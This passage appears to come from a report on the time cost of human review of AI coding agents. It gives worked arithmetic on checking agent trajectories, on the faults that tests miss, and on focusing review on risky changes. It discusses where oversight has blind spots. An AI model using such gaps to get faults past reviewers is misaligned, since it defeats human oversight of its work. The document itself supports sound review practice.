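A simple example shows how much time reviewing both results and process might take. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, and tests catch 12 of the faulty ones. A reviewer then reads the trajectories of the 88 changes that passed. If each takes four minutes, about the average in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, and the reviewer catches half of the remaining faults, they find four more in just under six hours, or one every 88 minutes. The four-minute figure comes from short web tasks, so a trajectory covering hours of programming would probably take much longer to read.

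The example also assumes that faults the tests miss are no harder than others to spot in the trajectory. They may well be harder, because without a failed test the reviewer has no obvious place to look.

Reading only the riskiest trajectories would take less time. If the reviewer could pick 22 changes containing six of the eight remaining faults, they would find three of them in 88 minutes, or one every 29 minutes. If they picked 22 at random, they would expect to find only one in the same time. He and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Changes with weak tests, late results or consequences that are hard to undo are good candidates for closer reading, whether a person or an AI wrote them.
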